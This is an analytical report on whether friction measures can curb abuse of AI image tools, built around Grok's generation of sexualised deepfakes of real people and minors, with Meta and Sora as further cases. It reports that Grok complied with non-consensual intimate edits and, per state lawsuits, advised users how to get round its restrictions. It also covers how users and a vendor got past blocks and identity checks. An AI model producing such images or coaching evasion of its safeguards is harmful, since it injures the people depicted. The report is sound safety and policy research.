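X had refused to give Fontana and colleagues data for research, so they set up ten accounts that checked Grok's latest public replies at random times. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and they could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had apparently complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or about 3% of the conversations with images.

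By then, X had limited Grok's image tool to paying users and added some blocks. The 3% therefore reflects what got through those controls, and the study has no earlier period to compare it with.

The true share may be higher. The researchers compared the model's labels for 200 conversations with their own judgements, and it seems to have missed only one abusive request among the 100 it had labelled harmless. If it missed the same proportion of the other 47,000 or so conversations it labelled harmless, there would be about 470 more cases and the share would be 4%, though one missed case is too few for a reliable estimate.

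| What the user asked for | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothes | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Less clothing or more nudity | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or extra people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |
| A different or see-through fabric | 14.7% |
| Larger body parts | 10.3% |
| A different cut of garment | 9.9% |
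| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| A different facial expression | 5.1% |

A trigger that checked only for undressing or nudity would have missed more than half of these conversations. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change, and many of the changes would be harmless in another picture. The text alone is sometimes not enough to judge a request, as when a user attaches a photo of a costume and asks Grok to put it on the person. A good trigger would have to take into account the instruction, all the pictures and the earlier conversation together.

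Fontana and colleagues describe much of this abuse as incremental editing, in which small changes add up to a sexualised image. Their figures show that users combine changes, but not how often they build up to an abusive image over several requests. The collected conversations averaged only about three posts, so users could easily have asked for several changes in a single request.

About 86% of the abusive conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. About 23% were private individuals, though this figure is unreliable because the model that classified people by public role was right only 52% of the time. The two most frequently targeted celebrities each appeared in only 28 conversations, so a trigger that recognised a short list of famous faces would miss most of the abuse.

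By these figures, universal friction would have interrupted about 33 image conversations for every abusive one that the researchers confirmed, while friction on only the flagged conversations would have interrupted fewer than two. Still, 42% of the flagged conversations were false alarms, compared with about 5% for Twitter's reply prompt. The researchers' model could use the finished image, so a trigger that ran before Grok generated anything would probably make more mistakes.

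### How generating differs from posting

A fake image can do harm before anyone posts it, because its maker can use it for blackmail or show it to friends on a phone. In Thorn's small group of creators, 27% said they had never shared what they made, so a prompt that appeared only before posting would not have reached them.

The user may also be in a different mood. One 15-year-old told Thorn that he had made a deepfake nude "just to see what it would look like", while a 14-year-old wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* distinguishes friction that restrains impulses from friction that interrupts "auto-pilot" behaviour. A prompt might interrupt a curious user's auto-pilot by making him think about the person in the picture, but the Twitter trial didn't test that.

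Someone whose image request fails can try it again within seconds, reworded or unchanged, because image generators don't always produce the same result. Someone who writes an insult can also rephrase it, but has less to gain from repeated tries. Before generating an image, a user can reconsider only the instruction, while someone writing a reply can reread exactly what other people will see.

Asking a public assistant like Grok for an image is more like posting than using a private image button is. The request is a post, so X could check it before it goes up, as Twitter did with replies. Other users can also see who asked for the image, which may embarrass some requesters and encourage others who want an audience.

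The table gives a judgement of each kind of friction, with the reasons below. "Mass-produced text" includes spam and fake reviews.

| Kind of friction | What seems to have worked in posting or searching | Most useful against | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | Rereading and thinking again | Harassment in public threads | Moderate in public, weak in private |
| Warning | Fear of the law | Intimate images, where making them is a crime | Moderate |
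| Delay | Time to rewrite or calm down | Harassment and mass-produced text | Weak |
| Rate limit | A cap on volume | Mass-produced text and repeated abuse | Strong for volume, weak for single images |
| Access condition | Keeping newcomers out | Casual abuse, and impersonation if users must prove who they are | Moderate |
| Consent step | No comparable trial | Intimate images and impersonation | Good in theory, untested |
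| Separate publishing step | An extra tap before sharing | Harassment and the spread of intimate images | Moderate for publishing, very weak for making |

### Confirmation prompts and warnings

A confirmation prompt should work best on someone who, in the middle of an argument, asks a public assistant to make fun of their opponent. That person is probably about as angry as someone typing an insult, and has the same audience. The effect would probably be small, as it was on Twitter.

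The case for friction is much weaker with intimate images that people make in private. A question about consent might make a curious user reconsider, but anyone can click "yes". A prompt would do even less against spam or impersonation for fraud, because people who do these things for money have usually made up their minds.

Even prompts about sharing may not carry over to AI-generated media. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, ran a survey experiment with 525 people in Colombia. Asking them to judge the accuracy of a headline made them less willing to share fake news, but had no significant effect on their willingness to share a harmless AI-generated video. This is weak evidence about abuse, since people have little reason to hold back a harmless video. Participants also didn't generate anything themselves.

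Warnings look more promising for intimate images. In the Australian decoy trials, mentioning the law or the police deterred many men. The threat should be more believable inside a social app, where the user is logged in and the company may have his card details. However, the threat depends on local law, and harassment that is merely cruel often isn't a crime.

Many people will already know the information in the warning. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people thought deepfake nudes harm the person shown, and only 19% thought it was legal for a minor to make one of someone else. A warning would therefore have to work mainly by reminding people of the law or making them fear getting caught.

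The closest field study of warnings inside a generative tool dealt with risks to the user, not misuse. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) followed 45 people who used ChatGPT or Claude with a browser extension that checked the chatbot's answers for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. The extension hid its findings for a week, then displayed them for a week.

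Afterwards, 44 of the 45 people agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they challenged or checked 10.8% of the flagged answers in the second week, compared with 8.7% in the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The notices were easy to ignore and never interrupted anyone, so a full-screen legal warning might do better. A small notice beside an image button could well raise awareness without changing behavior much.

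For mass-produced text, the nearest experiment comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On Stack Overflow, its site for programmers, it tested a banner reminding people of the policy against AI-generated content. Users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated, and the number of answers didn't change significantly. This is encouraging, but some people may have just disguised their AI-written answers better. The banner also appeared where people post, while most people using AI would have generated the text with a separate tool.

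*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content, reports that answers received more upvotes after the ban took effect, but users posted less and there were fewer first-time contributors. If these findings and the results of the banner test are both right, the banner reduced AI-generated posts without a similar loss of activity. However, the ban was already in force when Stack Exchange tested the banner, so a reminder without a ban might have achieved less.

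### Delays and rate limits

There is little evidence, even for posting, that a delay alone reduces abuse, so any conclusion about generating is weak. Warner and colleagues' keyboard experiment suggested that a wait helps most when people can use it to rewrite their message. Someone waiting for an image has nothing to rewrite and is probably used to waiting a few seconds. A delay might still spoil a cruel joke in a fast-moving thread, because the conversation would move on before the image appeared.

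Waiting can make people think more carefully about AI output when they want to get a task right. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to wait before seeing an AI's suggestions thought more analytically and relied on the AI less. This effect may not carry over to abusers, because someone who wants a humiliating picture isn't worried about whether the AI has made a mistake.

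Delays are more useful against high-volume misuse. A 30-second wait hardly matters to someone who wants one picture, but it adds more than eight hours to generating 1,000 fake reviews one after another. A spammer could divide the work among several accounts, so the delay would need to be combined with a limit on opening new ones.

Rate limits carry over more reliably because they don't depend on changing anyone's mind. A cap on generated messages restricts a spammer just as WhatsApp's forwarding limit restricts someone spreading a rumour. If the platform counts failed requests, the cap also limits how many times a user can try to get round a refusal.

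Rate limits are much less useful against intimate images, because one picture can be enough to humiliate someone. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, of whom 669 appeared only once. The other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20%. Those nine averaged about 34 abusive images each over 37 days, or roughly one a day. They probably made more than the sample includes, but a general limit of 20 images a day might never have affected them.

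A limit that tightened after abuse would do better. If X had recognised each user's first abusive image and prevented any more, it would have stopped 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. This is the most such a limit could have stopped in the sample, because it assumes that X detects abuse perfectly and that nobody uses a second account. Fontana and colleagues also think that targeted restrictions could reduce the problem without eliminating it.

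The 669 users who appeared once were not necessarily casual abusers. Some had probably made other images that the researchers didn't sample, and others may have stopped because they had the picture they wanted. If friction had stopped all 669 and nobody else, there would have been 44% fewer abusive images.

Platforms also need to be careful about what they limit, because users can work around some restrictions. When Chen and Gero restricted a chatbot to one sentence per answer, people broke their task into smaller requests and averaged six exchanges, compared with two on an ordinary chatbot. They also set a 20-word minimum with a filter for obvious repetition, but one participant got past it by adding strings of repeated letters. The participants were only trying to finish a short writing exercise, so someone with a stronger motive would presumably try harder.

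All six of Chen and Gero's designs made the exercise take longer, on average, than writing without AI. Friction that heavy would remove the speed that makes AI attractive to spammers, but it would also leave honest users little reason to use the tool.

### Access conditions and consent steps

Barriers to entry can keep people away from a community, as they seem to have done on Reddit, and a payment or identity check could do the same for an image tool. Such a check should discourage casual abusers of every kind, since someone only mildly curious may not want to enter a card number. An identity check also makes impersonation riskier, provided the platform keeps the record and acts on complaints.

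The inference is weaker for people who already pay for other reasons. The abusive images Fontana and colleagues found appeared after X introduced its payment requirement, so it didn't stop everyone. Their study can't show how many people the requirement did stop.

A consent step would address intimate images and visual impersonation most directly because it doesn't rely on the abuser's conscience. No trial of friction in posting or searching is closely comparable, so the case for a consent step rests on reasoning alone.

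The hard part is finding and asking the right person. In 57 of the 1,526 Grok cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, but Fontana and colleagues couldn't check whether this was true. In the other 1,469, users referred to someone else, who could in principle have agreed. If a trigger relied on wording, abusers would learn to avoid it by writing "me" instead of "her".

Since most of the abusive requests involved one person, the platform would usually need to ask only one person. It could ask the account that posted the photo, but that account might belong to a fan or a newspaper. YouTube has developed technology that lets people find and manage AI-generated videos showing their faces, according to Gao and colleagues. A platform could use similar matching before generating an image, at least for people who have registered their faces. Protecting everyone else would require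 the platform to refuse by default, which would also block many harmless edits.

Consent steps do little against mass-produced text, which often isn't about a particular person. They could help with a cloned voice or a realistic video, but a written message in someone else's name gives the platform no face or voice to match.

### A separate step before publishing

If Grok showed the image only to the user and waited for an instruction to post it, X would again separate generating an image from distributing it. The user could see the finished picture before deciding whether to post it, and the platform could check it in context. Twitter's experience with retweets suggests that even one extra tap can reduce sharing noticeably. The inference from retweets to Grok is reasonably strong for people who want to embarrass someone in a public thread, because the extra step interrupts posting itself.

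A publishing step could also involve the person affected. Gao and colleagues report that DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, requires users who name an artist in a prompt to its DreamUp tool to tag that artist when they submit the picture. Tagging makes it harder to use an artist's name without their finding out, though it doesn't amount to consent. A platform could similarly notify people before an edited photo of them goes up, although an abuser who wants his victim to see the picture might welcome that.

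The step does almost nothing to stop someone from making an image and keeping it. About 65% of the 24 creators in Thorn's sample had shared their images, and 30% had shared them with other students at their school. They could have done that by private message or by showing someone their phone, without posting publicly.

A private preview could remove one restraint on misuse, because some people may hold back from asking Grok for a sexual image when their followers can see the request. It would also hide failed and unpublished attempts from outsiders. Fontana and colleagues could count abusive requests only because Grok answered them in public.

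### The trial that is missing

A good field trial would randomly assign users to different kinds of friction for several months, long enough for habituation to appear. It should randomize by user rather than by request, because someone who sees a warning may word the next request differently. One group would see nothing new, a second would see a plain "continue" screen, a third would see the same screen with a warning, and a fourth would have to wait 30 seconds. A fifth would have to approve each image before it went public. Comparing these groups would help separate the effects of the message, the wait and the extra click.

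The platform couldn't responsibly let a control group make illegal images, so its existing blocks would have to stay in place for everyone. The trial could test friction on edits that are lawful but often unwelcome, such as putting a stranger in a revealing costume where the law allows it. For illegal requests, the platform could vary the message on the refusal screen and count how many users try again.

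Reviewers who don't know which group a user belonged to should judge a random sample of all the images, including those that didn't set off the trigger, in case users learn to avoid it. The researchers should also count how many different people the abusive images show, how many harmless edits users abandon, and how many similar images users upload from other tools. The last count would detect some displacement, but not images that people share elsewhere.

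The trial would have to be large. In the Grok study, about 4.2% of the people who asked for an image had at least one confirmed abusive case. If that were the starting rate, a trial would need about 5,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in that rate. Detecting a 6% reduction, like the one in offensive replies on Twitter, would take about 97,000 in each group.

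## What happened when X and Meta changed access to their image features

After X began charging for Grok's image tool in January 2026, Grok posted far fewer images, and a smaller share of them showed people in little clothing. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from the charge, because X added blocks within days, interest may have been fading anyway, and people could still use Grok for free elsewhere. Meta's case, from July, is weaker evidence of the effect of friction, because there appear to be no figures on misuse from before or after Meta withdrew its feature.

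### Two weeks of free editing

X users could already ask Grok to edit pictures in other people's posts, but in the mobile app they had to press and hold an image to find the option. In late December 2025, X added an edit button to its website that appeared when users moved the mouse over a picture, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). X gave people no way to refuse edits of their images. Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, xAI, announced the editing feature on 24 December.

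The new button probably wasn't the only cause of what followed. A timeline by Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, cites an analysis that found users getting revealing pictures from Grok on 20–22 December, then telling it to make the clothes transparent. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images that Grok posted in the nine days before 31 December, when the new feature had already been available for about a week. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many.

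So easy editing seems to have led to widespread misuse only after it got publicity. Many who joined in were presumably copying what they saw in their feeds, as one would expect of casual abusers.

X also had a rate limit throughout. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the image features as free at first, with daily limits. A daily limit per user does little when a very large number of users each make a few images, though there might have been even more without it.

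The best-known estimate of the abuse comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images.

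With a sample that large, chance is unlikely to have shifted the 65% by even one percentage point. The figure depends much more on CCDH's definition, which counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An image would count even if a woman had asked Grok to put her own photo in a bikini, so an unknown share of the 3 million sexualised images were made with the consent of the person shown. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on only 101 images in the sample, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

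Removing posts afterwards worked poorly. On 15 January, people could still open 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images stayed online at their direct addresses after the posts were gone.

### The charge and the routes that stayed free

On the night of Thursday 8 January, US time, X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers, though most reports date the change to 9 January. Anyone else who asked for an image got a reply inviting them to subscribe, which cost $8 a month according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*.

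An access condition like this could reduce abuse by costing money or making users easier to identify. Nolan (2026) interviewed the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder for *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Ajder doubted that identification would help much, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and knowing who made an image only helps once it exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had turned into explicit images, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. If their owners were also subscribers, the new charge cost them nothing extra. However, this is one person's experience, and popular targets may attract unusually committed abusers.

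Keeping a user's card number on file is a weak deterrent if the company rarely passes it to the police. Oregon alleges that xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US national clearinghouse since 2025, but that fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

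People also found simple ways to avoid the charge within hours, Tech Brew (2026) reported. Users could still get Grok to edit an image inside X without paying, according to NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction*. The separate Grok app stayed free, as Bloomberg noted, and so did the Grok website.

X had therefore charged mainly for images that Grok posted itself. Someone who made an image for free in the app still had to post it to show it to others, so the charge may have partly restored the separation between making an image and publishing it. X didn't present the charge that way, and nobody appears to have measured whether people took the extra step.

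### Blocks for everyone

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that this applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal.

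These measures are blocks, and they too had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website. According to *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, both could produce far more explicit images, including full nudity, than Grok did on X.

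Later in January, a group of state attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume of abusive images. According to the Oklahoma Attorney General, the group also wanted X users to be able to control whether Grok could edit their content. Neither the fee nor the blocks had given users that control.

### How much did the charge do?

*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the first report by the non-profit AI Forensics, found that 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images collected between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. In a new sample from 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

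The dates seem to favour the charge as the cause of the fall, because it had been in force for several days, while X announced its blocks only on the 14th. But X said it had already put them in place, so some filters may have been running earlier. AI Forensics itself took the fall as a sign that X had added safeguards. Other things had changed too. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who made illegal content would face consequences, two countries had blocked Grok, and some users had probably grown bored or moved to the free app.

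A charge can also reduce the number of sexualised images without reducing their share, so the share is a poor measure of the charge's effect. Suppose Grok posts 400,000 images a day, half of them sexualised, and a charge drives away nine in ten users of every kind. Grok would then post 40,000 images a day. The number of sexualised images would fall from 200,000 to 20,000, but they would still be half of the total.

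The share of sexualised images falls only if they decline faster than other images. A filter aimed at revealing clothing has that effect, but a charge would have it only if people who wanted sexualised images were less willing to pay than other users. They might be, since someone joining in a cruel joke may not want to spend $8 on it, but they might also be more willing. The drop from 53% to under 10% is therefore better evidence for filters than for payment.

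Conger and colleagues report that the total number of images fell significantly after X restricted the tool to subscribers. This is probably the best evidence that charging for access made a difference, although the total includes harmless images and leaves out any that people made in the app.

If the total number of images on X and the sexualised share both fell, the number of sexualised images must have fallen by a larger proportion than either. For example, if the total had halved while the sexualised share went from 53% to 10%, there would have been about 91% fewer sexualised images. That would be a large improvement for the people in the pictures, whatever caused it.

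X could separate the causes better with its own records. People who already subscribed before 9 January faced no new obstacle that day, so any fall in their sexualised requests in the next few days must have had another cause. A difference-in-differences comparison with everyone else would give a rough estimate of the charge's effect, though the two groups might have lost interest at different rates. X doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, and the halving of violations that it reported to Canada's privacy commissioner reflects all its measures combined.

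### Why 10% and 3% aren't comparable

Fontana and colleagues' later figure is about 3%, but the other measurements from early January show that it would be a mistake to read the sequence of 53%, 10% and 3% as a continuing fall in abuse.

| Who measured | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
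| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images with people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations where a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and got it | About 3% |

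The estimates from before the charge range from 41% to 85%, although they cover roughly the same fortnight and the same Grok account. Some of that variation may be real, since Oh looked at only 24 hours. Much of it must come from definitions, because Conger and colleagues counted only women and made a deliberately cautious estimate. If the choice of definition can double a figure, it can easily account for the difference between 10% and 3%.

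AI Forensics counted images, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted conversations. They also used different criteria. AI Forensics would count a picture of an invented woman in a bikini, which Fontana and colleagues would leave out because she isn't real. Fontana and colleagues would count an edit that enlarged a real woman's breasts under a jumper, though AI Forensics presumably wouldn't because she is fully dressed.

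Even the 3% is uncertain, because Fontana and colleagues couldn't retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations. Users or X had possibly deleted them, and abusive pictures are more likely to disappear. If all the missing pictures had been abusive, the share would have been nearly 6%.

The 3% figure also doesn't show how many people were harmed, because the study sampled Grok's replies and didn't measure how many images Grok posted in total. Three percent would be 15,000 images a day if Grok posted 500,000, but 1,500 if it posted 50,000. The study does show that abuse continued throughout the five weeks, after both the charge and the blocks, whereas a new craze would have shown up as a burst.

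### June to November

In June, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited a *Wired* investigation that found people could still make fake nudes with Grok. Reports like this prove that the safeguards had holes, but a reporter who looks for failures will find some even if they have become rare.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, along with X and xAI's successor companies. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that people kept producing abusive images after X restricted some features to paying users. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was in itself an unlawful trade practice. The Record (2026), in *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's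 generation of non-consensual sexual images*, reports that the states also claim Grok advises users on how to get round its restrictions.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Both states are seeking court orders against the practices, penalties, and the return of profits. State law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. As Popular AI points out, a court order could matter more than the money, because its wording would determine what the companies have to change and how much choice they have in how to do it.

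Some of Oregon's evidence is ambiguous. The state cites a rise in the child exploitation reports that X and xAI sent to the clearinghouse, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. More abuse could explain the rise, but so could better detection, and X was under heavy pressure in January to look harder for abuse.

The company answered that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said those responsible had broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had acted promptly, now screens every prompt and finished image, and keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics. xAI had already sued one user in July for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

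The company's description of determined abusers doesn't fit early January well. According to Kapoor, requests as plain as "remove her clothes" worked then, so users had little to circumvent. The description may better fit the people who remained after the blocks. If so, X could have stopped much of the January abuse by adding modest obstacles before launch, but adding more of the same kind now would achieve much less.

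### Meta's missing consent step

In July 2026 Meta launched an Instagram feature as part of its Muse Image model that let users generate AI images of someone by mentioning that person's public account. Users no longer had to find a suitable photo, save it and upload it to an image generator.

Meta included public accounts by default. Tutor notes that the company showed their owners no pop-up and sent them no notification, so many could have learned of the function only from the news or from seeing a picture of themselves. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out at once. Meta withdrew the function after the protests, saying it had meant to let people decide whether others could use their public posts in this way.

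Meta probably had the legal right to do this, because Instagram's terms let it create "derivative works" from what users post. But accepting those terms years ago is different from agreeing to let strangers make pictures of you. A consent step could have kept the function off until the account owner turned it on, or asked the owner about each request. Neither option would have required consent from other people in the photos, such as the owner's friends and children.

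After the withdrawal, people could still use the older method of saving a photo and putting it into a separate image generator. Social Media Today reports that Instagram also added a setting that lets users opt out of AI remixes of their content, which again requires the person depicted to act.

Unlike X, Meta removed the function for everyone, including people with harmless uses for it. There appear to be no figures on how many images people made with it or how many were abusive, so it is unknown whether restoring the old steps reduced abuse. The case does show that people object to features that make it easy to create images of someone without consent, even when the images aren't sexual.

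### Sora's consent step

In September 2025, OpenAI launched its Sora app, a social feed of AI-generated videos, with a consent step for people who wanted to appear in them. They first recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which OpenAI used to check their identity and copy their likeness. They then chose who could use their likeness, and could withdraw permission later. They could also see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI also used blocks on videos of living people who hadn't agreed.

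The system had problems almost immediately. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it had fooled the identity check within a day by using public footage of well-known people. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his consent, and OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had also decided to allow videos of historical figures, who can't consent. In October it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after users had made disrespectful ones.

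People who did consent could still appear in videos they hadn't expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let everyone use his likeness, and one popular video showed him shoplifting. OpenAI soon let people add written limits, such as a ban on political videos. Consenting once to all future videos is crude, but popular people would quickly tire of being asked about each one.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often the consent step failed, so nobody can compare Sora's rate of abuse with Grok's. The well-known failures mostly involved celebrities and the dead. An ordinary person who had never recorded a clip was probably much safer from Sora's users than from Grok's in early January, mainly because Sora refused by default. Meta could have done something similar on Instagram by letting users mention only accounts that had opted in.

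## What friction costs legitimate users

Most friction delays a legitimate user by a few seconds, but it affects a minority of users far more. Some people abandon lawful work when an extra screen interrupts them. A screen that appears only when triggered also implies that the user was about to do something wrong. Charges and identity checks exclude some people altogether, and identity checks reduce the anonymity of those who pass them. People who see unnecessary warnings also learn to ignore the important ones.

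### A worked example

Suppose users make 1,000 image requests, of which 30 are abusive. A trigger catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so a confirmation prompt appears for 27 abusive requests and about 48 legitimate ones. If the prompt deters 17% of those abusive requests, it prevents about five and interrupts roughly ten legitimate requests for each one prevented. Showing the prompt for every request would also prevent about five, but it would interrupt about 190 legitimate requests for each one prevented.

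The 30 is close to the 3% of Grok's image conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed as abusive. The 17% is the share of prompted replies that Twitter users cancelled or toned down, and it probably overstates how often someone who wants a sexual image in private would cancel or tone down a request. The 90% and the 5% are guesses.

The number of wrongful interruptions per abusive request prevented is the legitimate requests wrongly flagged (970 × 0.05) divided by the abusive requests the prompt prevents (30 × 0.9 × 0.17). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

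| Assumption changed | Wrongful interruptions per abusive request prevented, with the trigger | The same, with a prompt for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 190 |
| 3 abusive requests in 1,000 | 109 | 1,955 |
| 100 abusive requests in 1,000 | 2.9 | 53 |
| Trigger wrongly flags 1% | 2.1 | 190 |
| Trigger catches only 50% of abuse | 19 | 190 |
| 6% of abusers change course | 30 | 539 |
| 50% of abusers change course | 3.6 | 65 |

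Whether a prompt is reasonable depends heavily on how common abuse is. One that seems reasonable on a tool with Grok's record could be a nuisance on a tool where abuse is ten times rarer. The trigger's advantage over prompting everyone doesn't depend on how common abuse is. For the original trigger, that advantage is 18-fold, because an abusive request is 18 times as likely as a harmless one to set it off.

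Whether ten wrongful interruptions are too many depends on how much each one burdens the user. If clicking through takes five seconds, preventing one abusive request takes less than a minute of other people's time with the trigger, and about 16 minutes with a prompt for everyone. Either seems reasonable for preventing a fake nude, though perhaps not a mildly rude joke.

The requests that legitimate users abandon could easily be a greater loss than the seconds they spend on the prompt. If they gave up as often as abusers did, the triggered prompt would stop about eight lawful requests and five abusive ones. Legitimate users probably give up less often, since they have less to reconsider. But if everyone saw a prompt and even 1% of legitimate users gave up, about ten lawful requests would be lost, twice the number of abusive ones prevented.

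### Wrongful suspicion

Outside annotators judged that 5% of the replies that set off Twitter's trigger were not toxic. That is a much better result than in the example, where the trigger flags 5% of all harmless requests and nearly two thirds of the people who see the prompt are innocent. To match Twitter's accuracy, the example's trigger could wrongly flag only one or two of the 970 harmless requests, which would mean about one wrongful interruption for every three abusive requests prevented.

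If the 5% error rate held throughout the trial, Twitter wrongly prompted people about 10,600 times in six weeks. A trigger for image requests would probably be wrong more often. In the Grok study, 42% of the conversations that the researchers' model flagged were false alarms. If 17% of the abusers it caught had changed course when prompted, the prompts would have wrongly interrupted about four conversations for each abusive request they prevented.

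The annotators also overlooked some people who had a fair complaint. Katsaros and colleagues accept that a reply can seem toxic to several annotators and inoffensive to many other people. They also didn't measure how people felt about being prompted. Someone answering an abusive tweet might see the prompt as an unjustified obstacle to defending themselves, but if their answer was rude, the annotators would have counted the prompt as correct.

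Google's warning about child sexual abuse material also reaches people who are only following the news. Many Danes would have seen it after the politician's arrest if Denmark had had the warning box. Umbach and colleagues report that the experts who helped redesign the box also considered victims trying to report images of themselves and people worried about a relative. The new version therefore lists victim support and reporting services below the offers of help. Google hasn't published the share of warnings that reach these groups. The box takes them little time to read, but a warning meant for offenders may upset a victim.

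### Whose requests set off the trigger

False alarms affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) found high false-alarm rates when gender-queer people used reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for itself). A classifier that processes only the words can easily misclassify a joke between friends as an attack.

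More recent systems have similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails, models that screen users' requests to an AI system and the system's output. In sentences taken from the web, the guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people.

Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, because the researchers compared different sentences about each group instead of changing one word in the same sentence. A simple blocklist of sexual terms showed a gap of about the same size, so the web pages that mentioned transgender people may have contained more sexual language. Two students who reviewed a sample would have allowed 91.3% of the sentences the guardrails flagged, but this probably overstates the usual error rate, because the sample was chosen to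 include many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

Small differences add up for people who use a tool often. Someone who makes 20 harmless requests a day would get about 30 wrongful prompts a month at the 5% rate in the example. If their subject matter raised that rate as much as mentions of transgender people did in the audit, they would get 45 to 54.

In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of AI writing tools, many comedians were frustrated that the tools rejected their prompts when they asked for material from the perspective of someone with their own identity. A confirmation prompt would at least have let them continue, which is a good argument for using friction instead of a block when a classifier is unsure. But if a tool keeps asking a writer to reconsider jokes about her own life, she may still decide to use something else.

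### What steady participation misses

Prompted users on Twitter didn't write fewer replies overall, which is reasonable evidence that few people left because of the prompts. But it doesn't show that the burden on legitimate users was small. The total is too coarse to reflect even the replies that people cancelled, and wrongful prompts were rarer still, at about 0.1 per user.

A total also can't show what people stopped writing about. Someone who gives up on an argument about immigration and posts three replies about football raises the total. A small group that saw a disproportionate share of the prompts could have withdrawn without noticeably changing the average. More frequent friction can reduce the total itself, as Reddit's drafting feature did.

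Some interruptions also benefit the person interrupted. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* gives the example of Grammarly, a writing assistant that highlights gendered pronouns so that people don't use the wrong one by accident. A prompt about a photo could similarly save a well-meaning user from posting an edit that a friend would hate, and that shouldn't count as a cost.

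### Warnings that people stop noticing

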